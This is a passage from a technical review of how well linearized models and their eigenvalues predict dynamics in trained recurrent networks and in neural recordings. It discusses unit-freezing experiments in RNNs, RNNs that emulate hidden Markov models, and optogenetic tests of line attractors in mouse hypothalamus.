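The researchers also used their method in a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The linear model had the same eigenvalues at every step of every trial. Four of its rotation frequencies agreed closely with those from jPCA, a method for finding rotations in the network's activity. But jPCA fits only modes that rotate without growing or decaying, so the agreement does not test the predicted decay rates.

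### Interventions on individual units

In all 20 rhythm-switching networks, Yamaguti and Nakamura froze selected units at their average activity instead of displacing the whole state. Freezing the 10% of units with the shortest time constants removed the beta and gamma rhythms almost completely. Freezing the slowest 10% left a median of 79% of the beta power and 96% of the gamma power. This shows that the fast rhythms depend on fast units, but it doesn't test the eigenvalues of the intact network, because freezing a unit changes the Jacobian.

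In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, researchers trained networks of ReLU units to turn random input into symbol sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. Such a model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing the various symbols. Without input, each trained network settled at a single fixed point. With random input, its state circled along closed paths, lingering in slow regions and moving quickly between them. The researchers concluded that linearizing around the fixed point gives limited insight into this behavior.

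The researchers computed Jacobians throughout the area that the state visits. Almost every mode was contracting in the slow regions, and unstable modes were most common where transitions begin. They then started 30 runs from the same state with partly or completely different noise. Runs that began in a slow region spread apart, and some crossed to the next region while others did not. Runs that began during a transition stayed close together.

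Counting the unstable modes at the starting point would have led to the opposite prediction, because the slow regions had the fewest. But a run that starts in a slow region has more time to accumulate noise and reach an unstable one. The Jacobian at one point describes the first few steps and may not describe the dynamics once the state has moved elsewhere.

In a network that imitated two hidden states, the researchers also identified six "kick neurons", whose activity rises when a transition begins. Silencing them trapped the state in its current slow region, while doubling their activity carried it past the next one. As in a displacement test, the altered and unaltered runs started from the same state and received the same noise. But silencing a unit or doubling its activity changes the network's update rule for as long as the intervention lasts, while a displacement changes the state once.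 The result supports the proposed role of these units but doesn't measure how fast any mode decays.

### Stimulating neurons in mice

Experiments in mice have tested whether neural activity persists along one dimension and returns along another. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, studied hypothalamic neurons that are active during aggression in male mice. Their microscope could record and stimulate single neurons, but it required the mouse's head to be fixed, which prevented fighting. The same neurons also respond when a mouse watches others fight, so the researchers recorded them in nine head-fixed mice that were watching fights.

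The researchers fitted a model that switches between several linear systems to each mouse's recordings. The model had one slow dimension, which formed an approximate line attractor, and a faster dimension at right angles to it. After removing the fighting mice, they used light to activate the five neurons that contributed most to one dimension and responded reliably to stimulation. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

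In eight mice, stimulating neurons of the slow dimension raised activity along that dimension with each pulse. The activity then declined slowly and did not return to its original level before the next pulse. In seven mice, stimulating neurons of the fast dimension moved the activity off the attractor briefly, and it returned close to where it had started.

The researchers also combined the two stimulations, first moving the activity along the attractor through the slow-dimension neurons and then stimulating the fast-dimension neurons. The activity returned to its new position on the attractor rather than to the original baseline. A line attractor predicts this, but a single attracting fixed point would not explain it. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons outside both groups moved the activity along neither dimension.

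The results match the fitted model in direction, but they only loosely test its time constants. The slow time constants were roughly 50 to 200 seconds, so between 67% and 90% of a displacement should remain after 20 seconds, and a slow decline is consistent with that whole range. Repeated pulses test the time constants more precisely. If each pulse adds the same amount, a fourth pulse should raise the peak by about 0.3 times the first response for a time constant of 50 seconds, and by 0.7 times for 200 seconds. In the experiment, the accumulation leveled off after the third pulse. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the attractor has a limited length, in which case the linear prediction fails for larger displacements.

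In eight mice, the researchers stimulated single slow-dimension neurons and measured the area under the response curve of the other neurons in that dimension. Mice with longer fitted time constants had larger areas after the third pulse (r² = 0.87). This correlation may not show that the time constants predict how slowly the response decays, because the area depends on the strength of the response as well as its duration. If all mice responded equally strongly to each pulse, raising the time constant from 50 to 200 seconds would make the area over the next 20 seconds only about 1.5 times as large. The researchers used the area to measure how strongly the neurons excite one another, and the correlation may mostly reflect that.

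Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, found similar dynamics in the same brain area of female mice during mating. In 15 mice, the average time constant was 111 seconds in the slowest dimension and 25 seconds in the next. In three freely moving mice, they briefly inhibited the area with light. The activity moved off the attractor and returned after the light went off. They had excluded the inhibition and the 20 seconds after it from the data used for fitting, so the return tested a prediction of the model. With a time constant of 25 seconds, about 45% of a displacement should remain after 20 seconds. Comparing this with the recorded return would also test the predicted rate.

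Stimulating selected neurons also differs from pushing the state along an eigenvector. An eigenvector specifies an amount for every neuron, which can be negative. Vinograd and colleagues activated five neurons and could not lower the activity of others at the same time. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded neurons contribute equally to the slow direction. A push of size 1 spread equally over five of them has a component of only 0.5 along that direction, and the rest lies in other directions. Even if the linear model were exact, part of the response would probably fade quickly before the slow decay became visible. The network also responds during a two-second pulse, whereas an instantaneous displacement leaves it no time to respond before the push ends.

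The recordings may also leave out part of the state. Vinograd and colleagues simulated networks to find what could produce such long time constants. At the connection density they had estimated, only networks with slow chemical signaling, lasting around 20 seconds, reproduced the data. If the brain works this way, the full state includes the levels of these signals as well as the neurons' activity. Stimulating the neurons would then be like pushing only the hidden values of an LSTM and waiting for the cell values to respond. The measured decay would depend on how much of the push reached the slow signals, so a mismatch with the fitted time constant would not by itself refute the linear account.
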